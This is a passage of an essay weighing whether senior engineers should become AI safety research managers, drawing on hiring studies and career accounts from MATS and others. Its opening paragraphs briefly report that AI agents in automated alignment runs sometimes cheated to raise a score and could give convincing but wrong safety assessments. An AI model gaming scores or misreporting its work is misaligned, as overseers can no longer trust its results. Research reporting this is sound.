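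This leaves people with the harder parts of the research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) also expects experiments to be the easiest research to automate, and groups benchmark design with conceptual work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive anyone.

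Checking the agents' work takes a lot of effort. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, published in August 2026, found that each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents also sometimes cheated when told to raise a score. A senior engineer is unusually well prepared to read hundreds of code changes and spot the ones that are nonsense.

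*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a company study which found that agents across Anthropic spend more time waiting for people than working. Human attention is the limiting factor. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't establish whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Even if it does, a senior individual contributor can set the agents' tasks and check their results, and agents don't need the career advice or help with quarrels that people get from a manager.

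Good technical staff may still be scarce. David Demitri Africa cites the view of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that people who can carry out research well remain a key bottleneck, and notes that it is still uncertain how to gain much from coordinating many agents.

For now, there are plenty of juniors to manage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete programmes in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If demand for juniors to execute research falls, as MATS's interviewees expect, fellowships may have to shrink or teach fellows to direct agents and check their work. Some fellows already do this, as Chen and colleagues did when they built their system during a fellowship at Anthropic, and a manager who hasn't written code for two years would struggle to help them.

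## What happened to people who made or tried the move

Cameron Holmes spent about 18 months looking for a way into AI safety before MATS hired him. He writes in *About my Job* that he had studied aerospace engineering, then worked for ten years as a technical product manager in London, building benchmarking and analytics platforms for capital markets. By the end he was leading a team of product managers.

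While working full-time, he prepared by taking BlueDot's alignment course (which included a technical project), getting careers advice from 80,000 Hours and going to conferences to meet people. He applied to ten things and got no interviews. Shortly before he left his old firm, he helped run its internship programme. That turned out to be much like managing fellows, and it made him more confident that he would suit the job.

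Holmes took a substantial pay cut when he started at MATS in January 2025. He had worked out in advance the minimum income he needed, and had ruled out short contracts and grants because he wanted a stable job. Several months in, he said he was much happier. His colleagues cared about the same problem, and he had more free time because the AI safety work he used to do in the evenings was now his job. He later left MATS to manage research at the AI Security Institute, and found leaving one of the hardest decisions he had ever made.

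### Managers who came from research

Holmes's colleagues at MATS mostly came to the job from research. In MATS's post about the role, Daniel Filan says he came out of a PhD in AI at Berkeley not wanting a research career, but had enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. Jeffrey Heninger had worked on plasma physics for fusion power, taught undergraduates for several years and studied the history of technology. Avery Griffin quit a job to do AI safety research on a grant, joined MATS as a fellow and then managed other fellows.

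All three liked the contact with people. Griffin enjoyed seeing fellows arrive anxious and go on to publish good work, but found it hard to keep track of several projects at once. The three gave up being the main person behind any piece of research, though Filan became a co-author on one fellow's paper.

Another MATS manager, who prefers the title "research coach", wrote some advice after six months. The coach liked the variety and the chance to follow many research areas without specialising in one. The coach also dislikes doing research and doesn't find software engineering satisfying in itself. Many senior engineers do, so they would give up more by taking the job. The coach considered the pay at MATS excellent by the standards of most jobs but low compared with big technology companies, finance or the leading AI companies.

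The coach thought the most useful thing anyone could do at MATS was to help the organisation grow, rather than to coach fellows. Holmes suspected something similar about some of his internal projects. If they are right, estimates based on how much more fellows get done leave out the most valuable part of the job. An engineer persuaded by this should probably also look at jobs that consist entirely of building an organisation. Research management is one route into such jobs at MATS. Its staff biographies show that the chief of staff, interim scientific director and residency lead were all previously research managers there. Before that, the chief of staff had spent a decade at Uber building and leading science and research teams.

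These accounts lean favourable. Filan, Heninger and Griffin wrote in a recruitment post, alongside three glowing testimonials from former employees, and MATS's *Recruiting Lead* advert describes a aim to double the organisation by filling more than 40 full-time posts in a year. The coach, the most critical of them, thought most or all of the staff fell short of MATS's stated values but still called MATS hard to beat as an employer.

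### Where the engineers are

None of these people had been a staff engineer or an engineering manager. Holmes was a product manager and the others were scientists or researchers.

Among the roughly 30 research managers on MATS's staff page, at least 12 have doctorates, in subjects as varied as neuroscience and marine science. The group also includes a former diplomat, a litigator, an actuary and a baseball analyst. Of the four who had worked as software engineers or developers, one had also been a productivity coach, one had taught computer science at university, one had been a MATS fellow, and one had a PhD in deep reinforcement learning as well as 18 years' experience as a senior developer. The closest match to an engineering manager led a team of research engineers at a data company and has a PhD in AI.

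So engineers do get these jobs, but the biographies give little reason to think that engineering experience alone is enough. MATS advertised for a senior research manager with experience in both management and a technical industry. The advert seems aimed at a wider range of people than MATS has so far attracted, or at least hired.

Senior technical people also move into safety without moving into management. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes leaving Google's robotics team after eight years to join the safety team at Google DeepMind. He changed teams within one company, so outsiders can't infer much about their own chances from his move.

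Published accounts are very hard to find, both from staff engineers or engineering managers who became team leads in AI safety and from people who tried research management and regretted it. Some people may well have made the move inside AI companies, where new team leads have no particular reason to write about it. People who disliked the job may avoid saying so publicly because the field is small and their next employer probably knows their last one. Without such accounts, anyone advising a senior engineer to make this move has to extrapolate from people with different careers.

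### Experienced applicants who struggled to get in

Jim Chapman, who now runs operations at MATS, kept unusually good records of his job search. He was an urban planning consultant in his late fifties with degrees in mechanical and civil engineering, 30 years of leadership experience and no job application since 1994. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, Chapman (2025) counts about 740 hours of courses, conferences, applications and contract work up to the end of 2024, and conversations with roughly 140 people. He applied for 51 jobs and got 50 rejections. In the first four months of 2025, he did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total.

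MATS hired Chapman in June 2025. He thinks the skills he was offering had barely changed in two years, but that he now understood the field and its organisations and could name three referees he had met through work in or around it. Some of that work was unpaid, including six months as the part-time chief operating officer of a research startup. He acknowledges that he could afford to search for so long.

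Others are still looking or have stopped. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web developer who had prioritized the move since late 2025 and was still trying in June. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months spent mainly on applications, which the writer found discouraging. It advises people with savings and enough self-motivation to pick something that needs doing and start.

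The best evidence on such people comes from two interview studies about "generalists", a label covering operations and organisation-building as well as research management. For *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?*, the interviewers approached about 20 organisations and drew on eight interviews. Most interviewees hired mainly through personal connections. Open hiring rounds tended to produce either few applicants or applicants who didn't know the field. One leader of a small research organisation had no shortage, having just filled a post through a referral.

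In 2026 the same team published a second round of research on 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and 13 described this as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Seven reached a point where they felt unable to keep investing in the attempt. Five had started building something of their own instead.

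The organisations had plenty of applicants. One received 670 applications for a single special projects post. But interviewees on both sides said some posts stayed empty for months.

Most of these 18 people came forward after reading the first article, which had asked for people with experience of the problem, so they are not a random sample. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those who hadn't, and few of the details are about research management. The study is good evidence that experienced people can have a miserable time, but it can't show how often they do.

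### Why posts stay empty

One explanation is that employers are very cautious. Seven of the 18 professionals described conservative hiring, including employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A commenter on the first article, who had run a small AI safety group, gave a reason for this. An organisation that hires someone with little grasp of its strategy must either limit how far that person can be promoted or accept that they may one day make decisions they don't understand. That is a serious problem in a team of ten. But eight months is a long time to go without a manager if the organisation believes it has only a few years to make a difference.

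Employers may also fail to recognise good outsiders. Three organisations said they struggled to assess credentials from other fields, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Someone with ten years in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but couldn't find anyone to say what would count. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had been to the right events and knew the vocabulary.

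The number of applications makes this worse. By different accounts, recruiters spend from 30 seconds to about five minutes on each one, so reading 670 would take between five and a half and 56 hours. A recruiter who can't spare 56 hours will look for names and programmes they already know.

The remaining explanation is that many applicants aren't good enough. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. One recruiter had calls with candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats anecdotal reports that generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Two organisations that train generalists say that usually zero to five applicants per post do.

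That figure is hard to reconcile with the account of a hiring manager who told the interviewers that every round brought at least 20 people who looked qualified to advance immediately. The difference is partly in how they define "qualified". The organisations that reported zero to five counted only people who had meaningful knowledge of AI safety and a strong commitment to its mission, as well as general competence. A capable engineering manager who had read about the field for a month might be among the 20 without meeting those organisations' criteria.

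Work trials are the most direct evidence, because the employer sees the person work, but the finding about them comes from a single organisation. Another candidate reported a test that focused on different skills from those in the job description. Chapman's case suggests that the main problem is employers failing to recognise suitable candidates, since he got the job with much the same skills as before. But two years of learning about the field may have made him better at the job as well as easier to recognise as suitable.

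Employers' caution and their difficulty recognizing good outsiders probably explain much of this, since an employer who can't tell which outsiders are good has good reason to be cautious. Employers could find out how much by giving a short paid work test to a few randomly chosen applicants they had rejected on their CVs. If those applicants did nearly as well as those who passed the CV screen, the screen would be at fault.

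Some of the obstacles may be worth keeping. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argued that they select for people who are really committed, but accepted that family obligations can stop committed people too. Holmes and Chapman would both have passed that test of commitment. But a long search with little income also favors people with savings. Three interviewees said they could afford the move themselves but knew others attempting it who couldn't.

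The shortage, then, is of people whom AI safety organisations recognise as suitable and are willing to hire. There could still be many people who are able to do the work. Someone who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to read that senior generalists were scarce, because so many were attending the bootcamp.

The employer's caution in hiring strengthens the case for accepting an offer, because if the engineer declines, the post might stay empty even if the runner-up was capable. In the earlier example, managing was worth 1.08 times a fellow's output if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, compared with 0.36 if it would have been filled.

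The comparison is less favorable to research management for an engineer who is only thinking of applying. If the chance of eventually getting a post is one in four, the expected value falls to 0.25 × 1.08 = 0.27, before subtracting the months of preparation. That is slightly less than the 0.30 from the engineering job in the same example, assuming the engineer could get that job. The one-in-four chance is invented, and nobody seems to have published the real odds for research management.

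### Trying the work first

An engineer can fairly easily find out whether they like managing research. The easiest way is to manage an intern in their current job, as the MATS coach did. Holmes did something similar by helping with his firm's internships.

Part-time mentoring at Algoverse is closer to research management. Mentors comment on research plans and conference submissions, and Algoverse gives them training, a detailed guide and a weekly check-in. The coach rates it as the best single test. The coach lists working as a teaching assistant at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, next. Assistants lead discussions on technical and governance topics and give career advice, so the work would also expose gaps in an engineer's knowledge of the field. It tests teaching more than managing a project over several months.

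A three-month contract as a research manager is a much bigger commitment. A researcher argued for such contracts in May 2026, having managed six research groups at one fellowship and become a fellow at another. The proposed job covers five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows. In three months, a manager sees five mentors' styles and five sets of mistakes, while a researcher joining one project at a time would need more than a year to see as many. The manager also gets to know 15 to 20 fellows and five established researchers, any of whom might later provide a reference. Chapman's search suggests this could be worth more to an outsider than another course.

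The researcher concedes that contract managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects and can find the work emotionally taxing. The researcher also deliberately argues in favour of management, and is addressing researchers who have no full-time job and preferably already have a first-author paper. A senior engineer would have to resign or negotiate unpaid leave, with no promise of a post afterwards. Holmes had ruled out such an arrangement. A contract makes more sense for someone who is between jobs, or who has already mentored at Algoverse and wants to know whether they can mentor full-time.

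Applying is also a way for engineers to test whether the job suits them. The coach thought MATS's hiring process gave a good sense of the job, and got an offer about three months after first applying. But some of these processes take a long time, so an engineer should decide beforehand how many hours to spend on them. The coach suggests that engineers notice during these tests whether they enjoy helping other people with their work. The coach considers this enjoyment innate, unlike project management or knowledge of AI safety. An engineer who spends the mentoring sessions wishing they could take over the fellow's code would probably be happier in an engineering job.
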